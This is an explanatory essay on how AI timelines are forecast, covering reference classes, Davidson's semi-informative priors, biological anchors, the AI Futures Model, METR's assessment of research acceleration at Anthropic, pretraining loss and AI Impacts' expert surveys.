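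AI Impacts found no jump of more than ten years' progress in the ratings of chess programs from 1984 to 2018, or from AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition system that persuaded many researchers to use neural networks. But a jump in AI could be much smaller than that and still surprise people. If AI time horizons double every four months, ten years of progress is 30 doublings, or a factor of about a billion. A model that suddenly raised the horizon from 10 hours to 160 would be only sixteen months ahead of the trend, so AI Impacts would not count it, even though it would change what companies could do with AI.

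Steady progress can also cause a sudden change in use. Aeroplanes became faster and flew further every year after 1903, but they could not compete with ships across the Atlantic until one could cover the whole distance. When Alcock and Brown did so in 1919, they averaged about four times the speed of the fastest liner. Similarly, a coding agent could become a little more reliable each month but remain useless for unsupervised work until it is reliable enough for a company to stop checking every line.

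### Davidson's semi-informative priors

In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, Davidson (2021) uses reference classes to estimate when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive. He defines AGI as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a human and at no greater cost. He asks what someone should believe about its arrival if they had been isolated since 1956, when AI research began, and had since learned only how much effort went into the field and that nobody had yet succeeded. Their estimate is a prior, meaning a probability held before considering more detailed evidence, and it is "semi-informative" because it uses only a little information.

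The simplest version treats each year of research as a trial with the same unknown chance of success. The forecaster chooses a first-trial probability, f, which is the chance of success in the first year. After n failures, the chance that the next trial succeeds falls to 1/(n + 1/f). Multiplying the chances of failure in each of the next k trials makes most of the terms cancel, which leaves

chance of success within k trials = k/(n + k + 1/f − 1)

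By the end of 2020, researchers had failed to build AGI for 64 years, and Davidson wanted to estimate the chance that they would succeed in the next 16, by the end of 2036. Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule for events about which one knows nothing is equivalent to setting f = 1/2, which gives 16/(64 + 16 + 1), or about 20%. But the rule also implies that researchers in 1956 had a 50% chance of building AGI in their first year and a 91% chance within ten. Davidson considers this absurd because ambitious research projects rarely succeed so quickly.

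Setting f = 1/300 gives 16/(64 + 16 + 299), or about 4%. This value of f implies an even chance of success within 299 years, and about 25% within the first 100. Sixty-four years without success lower the chance for the next year only from 1 in 300 to 1 in 364. Davidson concludes that the failure to build AGI so far is not strong evidence against building it soon. To justify a much lower probability, someone would need to have expected from the start that the task would take many centuries, or to have other evidence.

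He based f on four reference classes. He thought the most relevant was ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build. He listed 11 successes in this class, with a median completion time of 75 years, and derived values of f between 1/3000 and 1/50. Technologies that transformed work and society suggested a value below 1/130. Mathematicians had resolved notable conjectures at a rate of about 1 in 170 a year. This class had the best data but seemed the least like AGI.

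The fourth class was a check on the other three. In the discussion of *Report on Semi-informative priors for AI timelines*, one reader pointed out that the same reasoning should apply to mind reading or radical life extension. Davidson had tried to allow for this by supposing that scientists were working on ten transformative technologies in 2020. He expected an average of less than 0.5 of them to arrive within a decade, which suggested keeping f below 1/100. He described all four arguments as fairly weak and settled on a range for f from 1/1000 to 1/100.

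Counting calendar years leaves out how much research is done in each one. Davidson therefore tried counting each 1% increase in the total years researchers had spent on AI as one trial. He estimated that this total was growing by about 11% a year, compared with 4.3% for American research in general. Each year of AI research therefore counts as about two and a half ordinary trials, which gives 159 past failures instead of 64, and 40 more trials by 2036. The formula gives 40/(159 + 40 + 299), or 8%. The extra failures lower the estimate a little, but the extra future trials raise it more.

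He also counted each 1% increase in the computing power used for the largest AI system.

| What counts as a trial | f = 1/1000 | f = 1/300 | f = 1/100 | f = 1/100, starting in 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
| 1% more researcher-years | 2% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
| 1% more computing power | 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |

The percentages are the chances of AGI by 2036, with f converted to suit each kind of trial. The last column assumes that serious attempts began only around 2000, when computing power comparable to the brain's first became affordable, so earlier failures hardly count. The middle two figures for computing power already give this late start half the weight. Without the late start, Davidson's central estimate for computing power would have been about 10%. He combined the different versions, allowed for the possibility that AGI is impossible, and arrived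 at 8%. Other plausible choices gave anything from 1% to 18%.

The model's main weakness is that it leaves out how close AI is to AGI. If nobody has built AGI by the end of 2026, the calendar-year formula, with 70 failures and f = 1/300, will give a 4.2% chance of success in the following 16 years. That is the same chance as at the end of 2020, although AI agents now write software that no system could have written then. Davidson acknowledges that some people will consider this the most important evidence available. His result is only a starting point for forecasters, because it leaves out most of what researchers have learned about AI.

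The idea of a first trial is also somewhat artificial. A reader of *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”*, an explanation of the model, objected that no clear first trial exists. The reader went too far in calling the approach useless, because Davidson shows that splitting years into months barely changes the answer if f is lowered to match, and that a model requiring several steps in sequence gives similar results after about fifty years. But the reader is right that no observation can reveal f, which comes from the forecaster's judgement about which past projects resemble AGI.

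### Every case belongs to many classes

Statisticians and philosophers call this the reference-class problem. *Analogy Expertise and Experience*, an article on legal reasoning, illustrates it with a green hat and a green truck, which share a colour but little else. A forecaster must decide which similarities matter before judging whether two cases are similar enough, but a forecaster who knew what determines how long a technology takes to arrive would need the analogy less.

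The choice of reference class can decide the result. Davidson's most relevant class alone supports values of f that put the chance of AGI by 2036 at 0.5% or 12%. His reviewers proposed other classes, including hard business problems, the time from first conceiving of a technology to building it, and ancient ambitions such as immortality, cheaply turning lead into gold and flying to the moon. If AGI is an ancient ambition with a history of failure since 5000 BC, the calendar-year formula gives about 0.2%. Davidson replies that there was much less technological progress in a Bronze Age year than in a modern one. Adjusting for that brings the estimate back to about 3%, but the adjustment depends on a judgement about what matters.

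Forecasters can also choose an analogy because it supports a decision they want to make. Green and Armstrong describe how the US Environmental Protection Agency approved an oil refinery in Eastport, Maine, by comparing it only to the port of Milford Haven in Wales. Two researchers objected in 1986 that Milford Haven had not been operating long enough to show that it was safe. Ten years later, a supertanker ran aground near Milford Haven and spilled about 70,000 tonnes of oil. People who compare AI to fusion or to the Wright brothers may also be choosing analogies that support decisions they want to make.

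Analogies can also mislead when two things look alike but work differently. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) argues that AI researchers have repeatedly made overconfident predictions because they misunderstand intelligence. In a talk described in a workshop report, *Foundations of Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems* (2021), Mitchell said that people naturally describe a program that extracts information from a text as "reading" it, and may then assume that it does what a human reader does. She also warned against assuming that progress on one narrow task is progress towards general intelligence. Forecasters could make both mistakes about a coding agent that passes the same tests as a human programmer. The programmer may also have noticed that the specification was wrong, which the tests don't measure.

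Mitchell considers analogy central to intelligence, and her own argument relies on a reference class, the earlier periods of excitement about AI that ended in disappointment and funding cuts. There have been only a few of these, and the technology was different each time. In 2021 she said that three long-promised technologies had proved harder than expected. Household robots are still at an early stage, but millions of people were talking to chatbots within two years, and driverless taxis now operate in more than a dozen American cities. Her explanation of past overconfidence may be right, but it does not show that the next promised technology will also arrive late.

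Finally, how the examples in a reference class were chosen matters as much as how many there are. Davidson's 11 technologies took a median of 75 years, but all of them succeeded. If there was one omitted failure for every success, the chance of finishing within 75 years was about 25%, not 50%. He tries to correct for this in his more conservative estimate, though nobody has a list of the failures. AI Impacts has the opposite problem because it looked specifically for trends that jumped.

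### The loose use of "outside view"

Some forecasters treat any comparison as more objective than a detailed argument because they call it the outside view. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, objects to this in *Taboo “Outside View”* (2021). He had recommended that people use the outside view more after reading the research on superforecasters, but he came to think that the term now covered too many different things, including trend extrapolation, deference to experts and distrust of anything that sounds strange. He suggests that people name the method they are using.

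Flyvbjerg's figures support adjusting a railway budget with data from many other railways. A forecaster who compares AI with electricity may call that the outside view, but it is a single analogy, so Flyvbjerg's figures don't support it. Kokotajlo disputes the claim that forecasters must rely on outside views about a very rapid takeoff of AGI because nobody has ever seen one. He thinks this is backwards, since reference classes are most useful when there are many past examples of the same event.

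He does not show that a few past cases are useless. Even a weak comparison may reveal an error in one person's unaided guess. The strength of the conclusion should depend on the number of cases and how similar they are, whatever the forecaster calls the method.

### How to make the choice of class less arbitrary

Using several reference classes shows how much a forecast depends on any one of them. Davidson recommends deriving an estimate from each and giving more weight to the classes that seem more relevant. The experiment on conflicts only partly supports this advice. Experts who thought of several analogies did better, but Green and Armstrong used only the closest analogy to get those results. When they tried four ways of combining all 210 analogies, accuracy fell to 39–40%. A poor analogy can therefore make a forecast worse, and averaging every analogy that comes to mind is not obviously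 better than choosing carefully.

Choosing the classes and the rule before seeing the result also helps. Green and Armstrong did this with their rule, so their 46% can't be the best result from five attempts. A forecaster who writes down three classes, with reasons, before looking up how long their members took has less freedom to pick convenient ones. The reasons may still be wrong, but other people can criticise them without suspecting that the forecaster started from the answer.

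Forecasters should define a reference class by features that plausibly affect speed. Mueller and colleagues did this for geothermal power by rating its complexity and customisation instead of asking which technology it resembled most. For AI, *Observed patterns around major technological advancements* considers whether powerful systems will be more like large ships and buildings, which are mostly scaled-up versions of earlier ones, or like lasers and nuclear weapons, which depend on new physical effects. This question is more useful than asking whether AI resembles nuclear weapons in general, because researchers can look for evidence about how much of AI's progress comes from scale.

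A forecaster can also change the weights on different classes as evidence arrives. Suppose she wants to know when a large bank will first release AI-written code without human review. She puts the chance at 20% a year based on other software tools, but at 2% a year based on safety-critical automation. Her forecast still depends heavily on how she weights the two classes. The chance within five years is 38% with equal weights, 53% with weights of three to one in favour of software tools, and 24% with the reverse.

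If five years pass and no bank has done it, that outcome will have been much more likely under the automation class than under the software tools class. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities, then reduces the weight on software tools from 50% to about 27%, and her estimate for the following year drops from 11% to about 7%. If a bank does it in the first year, the weight on software tools rises to about 91%, and she can use the new weight to forecast when insurers will follow. Davidson used the same kind of update to reduce the weight of models that had forecast AGI before 2020.

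## Money, computing power and researchers as predictors

Davidson's estimate of the chance of AGI by 2036 rose from 4% to 8% when he counted research effort instead of calendar years. Counting effort makes sense only if more of it brings a breakthrough forward by a fairly predictable amount. In other fields, each extra researcher has tended to add less over time.

### Falling research productivity

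In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb defined research productivity as a technology's growth rate divided by the number of researchers working on it. From the early 1970s to 2014, the density of transistors on a chip grew by about 35% a year, roughly as Moore's law predicts, while the number of researchers grew 18-fold. Research productivity in the field thus fell by almost 7% a year, halving about every ten years. For the American economy as a whole, Bloom and his colleagues found that research productivity had halved about every 13 years since the 1930s.

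Anyone who extrapolates Moore's law is therefore assuming that chip makers will keep adding researchers. On these figures, if they had doubled their research staff overnight and then held it constant, progress would have been twice as fast at first but back to the old rate after about seven years, because the researchers would have used up the easier ideas sooner.

This result depends on measuring progress in percentages. In absolute numbers, each researcher now adds far more transistors to a chip than one did in 1971. Percentages are the natural unit for extrapolating growth, but they don't measure how much research it takes to invent something new.

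### Apollo and the war on cancer

Governments have sometimes tried to buy a breakthrough by a fixed date. When President Kennedy proposed landing a man on the moon before 1970, the United States had only 15 minutes of experience with human spaceflight. But physicists had understood the motion of rockets and moons for centuries, and engineers had working rockets they could enlarge. Congress provided about $25 billion, and Apollo 11 landed in July 1969.

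In January 1971, President Nixon called for the same kind of effort against cancer, and he signed the National Cancer Act that December. Some campaigners hoped for a cure by 1976, the country's 200th birthday, but nobody yet knew what made a cell cancerous. In 1976, Michael Bishop and Harold Varmus published the first proof that a cancer gene could come from a normal gene. The age-adjusted American death rate from cancer kept rising until 1991. It has since fallen by about a third, partly because fewer people smoke.

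The moon landing was also a clearer goal, since it was one event and cancer is hundreds of diseases. Two hand-picked cases can't prove much, but they suggest that budgets predict dates much better when the remaining work is engineering. The same question about budgets and dates arose with fusion, where governments never provided the money that forecasters had assumed in their early predictions.

AI development has something in common with both programmes. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI led by Jared Kaplan found that language models' prediction errors fell smoothly, by about 11% for each tenfold increase in the computing power used for training. Developers therefore had good reason to expect that a bigger model would predict text better, but they did not know which new abilities it would have.

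### From money to effective compute

An input-based AI forecast starts with how much money developers will spend on training. Dividing that by the price of computing gives the number of calculations they can afford. The forecaster then adjusts for algorithmic progress, because better methods get the same performance from fewer calculations. The result is called effective compute:

effective compute = (spending ÷ price per calculation) × algorithmic efficiency

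Suppose a developer spends 2.5 times as much on training as last year, the price of computing falls 30%, and better algorithms make each calculation three times as useful. The developer can afford about 3.6 times as many calculations, so its effective compute grows almost 11-fold.

The forecaster must also decide how much effective compute the milestone requires. If it requires R times as much as developers have now, and effective compute grows by a factor of g each year, the milestone is log R ÷ log g years away. A milestone that requires a trillion times as much is about 22 years away if g is 3.6, and about 12 if g is 10.7.

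The forecast date depends on the logarithm of the requirement, R, so even a large error in R changes the date little. At the faster growth rate, underestimating R by a factor of a thousand makes the forecast about three years too early. An error in the growth rate matters more because it compounds every year.

Spending on AI is growing fast. In February 2026, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft planned to invest roughly $650 billion that year, mostly in data centres and equipment for AI, compared with about $400 billion in 2025. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, raised $30 billion from investors the same month. If the four companies' investment kept growing by 60% a year, it would exceed $4 trillion in 2030, about a seventh of the current American economy. Forecasters who look more than a few years ahead therefore have to assume that this growth will slow at some point.

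How soon growth in computing power slows depends partly on whether AI companies earn enough to pay for more of it. According to Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, the combined revenue of leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025, and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. Combined growth can speed up even if no single company's growth does. OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- or fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold, so combined growth sped up as Anthropic's share of revenue rose.

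### Cotra's biological anchors

Cotra's 2020 report on "biological anchors" is the best-known forecast of this kind. She forecast when transformative AI would arrive, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. As the blogger Scott Alexander explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, she first estimated how much computation a human brain does, then how much computation it would take to train a neural network of similar power, allowing for better algorithms.

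Nobody knew how much training such an AI would need, so Cotra took a weighted average of several guesses, which she called anchors. One counted all the computation animal brains did over the course of evolution. Others depended on whether the AI would have to learn to plan over seconds or over years. Her median arrival date was in the early 2050s, and she gave less than a 10% chance that the AI would arrive as early as many forecasters now expect.

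Transformative AI has not arrived, but Cotra's inputs can already be checked. Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, published on Astral Codex Ten, reviews them using John Crox's 2025 comparison with data from the research organisation Epoch AI. Cotra was close on how much companies would spend and how quickly computing would become cheaper, so she more or less foresaw the boom in data centres. But she expected algorithms to become about 30% more efficient each year, and the measured figure was about 200%. Effective compute, which combines all three factors, grew 10.7-fold a year instead of the expected 3.6-fold. Algorithmic progress accounts for about three quarters of that gap on a logarithmic scale.

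Cotra wrote that she spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of the model. Her main source was a study of image recognition by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown. They found that the computing power needed to match AlexNet, a 2012 system, fell 44-fold in seven years, or about 70% more efficiency a year. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI because researchers can more directly improve performance on a narrow, well-defined task. Alexander thinks she should have assumed faster progress instead, because matching an old system is an easy task on which researchers have already made most of the available gains.

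When Crox put Epoch AI's figures into Davidson's 2023 version of the model, the forecast moved from 2043 to 2030. Alexander considers this a success for the method, because correcting only one or two numbers produced a date that now seems reasonable. The result is good evidence that effective compute was worth tracking, but weaker evidence for 2030, because nobody will know whether the anchors were right until someone builds the AI.

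Even the corrected figure for algorithms is uncertain. Epoch AI estimates that the training compute needed for a given capability falls several-fold each year, possibly tenfold or more. It also warns that relaxing some statistical assumptions could change some estimates by almost a factor of ten.

Most critics attacked the anchors, but removing all but the most plausible one barely changes the result. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist came closer to the real problem by arguing that such an elaborate model could depend on one or two guesses, and mentioned algorithmic progress almost in passing. Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, objected that Cotra had used single values instead of ranges for important inputs. Ranges would have made the forecast less confident and might have shown her where to spend more time.

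### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project's model also uses effective compute, but it adds a feedback loop in which AI that helps with research makes algorithms improve faster, which produces better AI. Its first major milestone is the Automated Coder, which *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) defines as the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.

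The forecasters initially used METR's time horizons to set the effective compute needed for an Automated Coder. In April 2026, Kokotajlo lowered his estimate of the required 80% time horizon from three years to one, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At his estimated doubling time of four months, that change alone brings the date forward by about six months. He had also shortened his estimate of the doubling time, from 5.5 months, after METR revised its measure and newer models continued the fast trend.

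In their August 2026 report, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead acknowledged that time horizons have "huge weaknesses" as an anchor. Nobody knows which horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite horizon does. They added two anchors, AI companies' revenue and how much AI speeds up the companies' own programmers. They prefer the second, which they call coding uplift.

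The simplest version of the uplift method assumes that the speed-up minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's median estimates were a current speed-up of 2x, a doubling time of five months and a required speed-up of 20x. The speed-up minus one therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a forecast of May 2028.

The answer depends heavily on how much AI already helps.

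| Current speed-up | Basis for the figure | Automated Coder arrives |
|---|---|---|
| 1.04x | Low end of a METR study, which METR thinks is biased downward | Spring 2030 |
| 2x | Kokotajlo's median | May 2028 |
| 4x | Survey of Anthropic staff, April 2026 | Autumn 2027 |

By comparison, raising the requirement from 20x to 32x delays the date by less than four months. Estimates of the current speed-up range from almost nothing to fourfold, even though it should be the easiest of the three numbers to measure. Staff surveys are a poor way to resolve this disagreement. METR (2026) found that a survey used in an Anthropic risk report provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, partly because of its small sample and the framing of its questions. Output is also hard to interpret. METR (2026) notes that Anthropic's programmers merged eight times as many lines of code with one model,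 but that lines of code are a poor measure of research productivity.

The three anchors gave similar dates, which Lifland and colleagues found somewhat encouraging. This is weaker evidence than agreement between three independent forecasts, because the anchors feed into the same model and the same people chose the inputs.

| Forecaster | Median, start of 2026 | Median, April | Median, August | August 80% range |
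|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | Late 2029 | Mid 2028 | November 2027 | January 2027 to April 2030 |
| Lifland | Early 2032 | Mid 2030 | January 2030 | June 2027 to October 2070 |
| Halstead | – | – | January 2029 | January 2027 to January 2050 |

All the August dates assume that companies go as fast as technically feasible. The forecasters had moved their dates later during 2025, so not every update has made them earlier. But three people using the same model had medians more than two years apart, and Lifland thought there was a 10% chance that the milestone would arrive after 2070.

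### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The model's first hard test came in November. METR had spent eleven weeks studying how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, using internal data and about fifteen staff interviews. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

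The main published evidence comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The score rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'.

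Outsiders can't check most of the rest. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers should not assume it would settle the matter.

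Within a week, the AI Futures Project calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) that METR's figures imply a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of its model, Kokotajlo's, had given less than a 4% chance of an acceleration that large by November.

If METR is right, a single result that the model gave a 4% chance is strong evidence against the model, though it does not refute it. The forecasters treated it as strong evidence, and all of them now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows development. They define this as roughly the point at which a company would prefer a fully automated research staff to the best human researchers working without AI. In August, Kokotajlo had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

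Several of the forecasters' methods support the new date. Simple extrapolations mostly point to between July 2027 and the middle of 2028. When the forecasters kept only the model's simulated futures that matched November's figure of a 1.7-fold acceleration, the median was February 2027. That result needs caution because it relies on a small share of simulations that were very unlikely under the model and may have matched the figure for the wrong reasons. When the forecasters also required a 1.2-fold acceleration in May, the date moved later.

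*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains why researchers would have to speed up by far more than a factor of two to double overall progress. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. AI research improves algorithms but does not directly produce more chips for training, so algorithms must improve roughly 2.5 to 3 times as fast for total progress to double. Researchers also need computing power for experiments. If labour and experiments matter equally, and only labour speeds up, the increase in labour must be the square of the increase in algorithmic progress. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra puts this at four to nine times. She raises it to about ten because faster research uses up the easier ideas sooner, as Bloom and his colleagues would expect.

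Staff at Anthropic informally reported a speed-up of about 12x, which fits the calculation. However, each step magnifies any error in the starting figure. Using the growth rates from the review of Cotra's anchors, doubling the pace of progress requires about a tenfold speed-up of labour, even before the last adjustment. The required speed-up is less than threefold if progress is only 1.3 times as fast, and about 28-fold if it is three times as fast.

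Other proposed explanations give AI a smaller role in the speedup. In a comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024), nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's progress on the public index roughly doubled in speed in 2024, around the time it introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. AI agents were too weak at the time to have been the cause. Anthropic's progress sped up by a similar amount a year later, so Anthropic may simply have been later to adopt the same kind of training on a large scale. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) finds that the data also fit a one-off jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos model, followed by progress 1.63 times as fast as before.

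These explanations imply different forecasts. If AI is causing the acceleration, better AI should increase it further. A new training method or a larger model would raise performance or its growth rate, but might not do so again. METR's evidence that AI is the cause is redacted, so the public data support a recent acceleration much better than they support a growing one.

### OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

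Developers build a language model in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text. In reinforcement learning, it learns to solve problems and follow instructions by being rewarded for good results. Pretraining loss, also called log-perplexity, measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen. With the usual natural logarithms, a loss of 0.99 means the model gave the correct next piece of text a probability of about 37% on average (a geometric mean), and a loss of 0.76 means about 47%.

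On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's record of this measure. Pachocki (2026) argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that AI companies should use the measure to compare their progress and set shared safety standards. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. A model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics.

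*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for METR, covers 13 models tested on OpenAI's own code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, then about seven times as fast, by 0.156 a year. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70. Getting from 0.76 to 0.69 would take more than three years at the old rate but between five and six months at the new one.

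The acceleration may not last. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) suggests that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then applied two years of research at once in a model finished around March 2026. If so, the steep line shows the company catching up. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) also mentions a possible measurement problem, because GPT-4o and later models divide text into different units from earlier models and OpenAI may not have corrected for this.

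More importantly for forecasting, loss can stay almost the same while abilities improve greatly. Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI's loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, although GPT-5.2 could do far more. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, reports that two models from that period, GPT-4o and o3, had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a measure of capability, largely because o3 had more reinforcement learning.

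In December, Kaplan published Anthropic's loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Kaplan, who led the 2020 study of training and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, considers loss an excellent way to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but notes that it leaves out reinforcement learning. OpenAI's loss broke its trend in 2026, but two broader measures of capability did not, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). METR tentatively attributes the mismatch to differences in how much models gain from producing longer answers.

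### Average performance, particular abilities and dependability

Input models are most useful for "what if" questions. If a milestone needs a thousand times today's effective compute, it is about three years away at 10.7-fold growth a year. If governments stopped all growth in computing power but algorithms kept improving threefold a year, it would be about six years away, and probably more, because researchers would have less computing power for experiments. Expert surveys and analogies with electricity are much less direct ways to answer that question.

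Money, computing power and researchers are also good predictors that the next generation of models will be better on average. Cotra foresaw in 2020 that larger training runs would keep producing better models, when many researchers doubted it. Her large error was about how fast the inputs would grow, and a more careful study of algorithmic progress might have prevented part of it.

Predicting a particular ability is much harder. After OpenAI published its loss data, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky said that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. Pachocki's range of 0.68 to 0.70 specifies the input precisely, but "transformative capabilities" could mean many things. Progress can also differ between tasks that seem alike. Epoch AI found that AI capabilities accelerated around the arrival of reasoning models on three of four measures. The fourth gives models only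 five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that developers had not trained their models for such conditions. A forecast based on the other three could be too optimistic for a bank whose old systems impose similar limits.

The Automated Coder milestone names an ability, but reaching it would not necessarily mean that AI writes trustworthy code. The definition depends on whether a company would rather lose its human engineers or its AI, and does not specify how often the code may fail or who has to find the mistakes. A company might prefer AI alone to human engineers alone because the AI produces twenty times as much, and still want people to check what it writes.

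Loss is even less informative about rare mistakes because it averages over everything the model predicts. Suppose one piece of code in 100,000 determines whether a payment goes through twice. If a new model raises the probability it gives to the correct version from 1% to 99%, its average loss falls by less than 0.00005. That is about 0.03% of the improvement OpenAI's models now make in a year, but it could determine whether a payroll company can trust the software. Forecasters have to count such failures directly to predict when AI will get these lines right.

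## What surveys of AI researchers can and cannot tell

Forecasts based on computing power depend heavily on a few people's assumptions about what that power will make possible. Surveys collect the opinions of many more people. The best-known surveys of AI researchers are the four that AI Impacts has run since 2016, led by Katja Grace.

In 2016 and 2022, AI Impacts invited researchers who had recently published at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences, to take its survey. In October 2023, it added three more conferences and a journal, and offered respondents $50 each. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* reports that 2,778 of the 18,459 researchers with working email addresses answered at least one question, a response rate of 15%, somewhat lower than in 2016. A fourth survey followed in December 2024, and AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*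 summarizes its respondents' view of advanced AI as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought".

The main milestone is high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), the point at which unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. AI Impacts asked other respondents about "full automation of labour", when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply. It told both groups to consider what would be feasible, not what people would adopt. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) gives the combined forecasts.

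| Survey | Respondents | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of full automation of labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | After 2121 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |

The HLMI date moved by one year between 2016 and 2022, then by 13 years in just over a year. (AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* gives 2059 for the 2022 survey because it was published before some small corrections were made.) The year with a 10% chance of HLMI moved less, from 2029 to 2027.

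### From three answers to one curve

AI Impacts asked half the respondents in which year HLMI would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. It asked the other half how likely HLMI was within 10, 20 and 40 years. Either way, each person gave three points on a curve of probability over time.

Grace and her colleagues fitted a smooth curve, a gamma distribution, to each person's three points. They then averaged everyone's probabilities for each year. The average reached 50% in 2047, which could have happened even if few respondents named a year close to that.

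A gamma curve has only two adjustable numbers, so it often can't pass through all three points. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, found some very poor fits. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%. But when he used curves that matched every answer exactly, the combined forecast hardly changed.

The choice between averaging the curves and taking their median matters more. Suppose five researchers give these probabilities:

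| | Individual answers | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI by 2040 | 1%, 3%, 10%, 70%, 90% | 35% | 10% |
| HLMI by 2080 | 20%, 60%, 95%, 99%, 99% | 75% | 95% |

Two confident people raise the mean probability for 2040, and two doubters lower it for 2080. The median doesn't depend on how extreme their answers are, so it is lower than the mean in 2040 and higher in 2080. Adamczewski found this pattern for HLMI, full automation of labour and all four individual occupations in the survey. He prefers the median, mainly because it gives the same result whether one combines probabilities or years, but he has very low confidence that it is the better method.

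Some forecasters recommend combining answers with the geometric mean of the odds, which gives more weight to extreme answers. The ordinary mean of 0.1% and 10% is about 5%, while the geometric method gives about 1%. The geometric method fails on this survey because many people answered 0% or 100%. A single 0% can make the combined forecast zero, however many people gave higher answers.

### How wording changes the date

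AI Impacts randomly assigned respondents different questions, so large differences between the groups' answers must come from the questions, not the people. Adamczewski lists the median 2023 answers before any curve-fitting.

| | Asked for a number of years | Asked for a probability |
|---|---|---|
| HLMI | 10% in 5 years, 50% in 20, 90% in 50 | 10% within 10 years, 30% within 20, 50% within 40 |
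| Full automation of labour | 10% in 40 years, 50% in 70, 90% in 100 | 0% within 10 years, 2% within 20, 10% within 50 |

Researchers gave HLMI an even chance of arriving within 20 years when asked for a number of years, but within 40 when asked for a probability. The fitted curves show the same effect, with 17 years for the first group and 34 for the second. The published date of 2047 therefore combines a date of about 2040 with one of about 2057. Grace and colleagues give the two equal weight because they don't know which way of asking is more accurate.

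The gap between tasks and occupations is larger still, at 69 years. It is also odd, because an occupation is more or less a collection of tasks, so machines that could do every task better than people should be able to do every occupation too. But respondents asked for a probability gave a median chance within 20 years of 30% for all tasks and 2% for all occupations.

Grace and her colleagues suggest several possible reasons. They told only the HLMI group to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before asking about all occupations, they asked about truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and had respondents name a job likely to be among the last automated. Thinking about a surgeon may make full automation seem further away. Some respondents may also have ignored the instructions and estimated when employers would actually replace workers.

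Both effects are larger than the 13-year shift in the forecast between 2022 and 2023. That shift can still be informative, because AI Impacts worded the HLMI question the same way both times, and a change in answers to the same question is better evidence than the forecast date itself.

### Adamczewski's combined forecast

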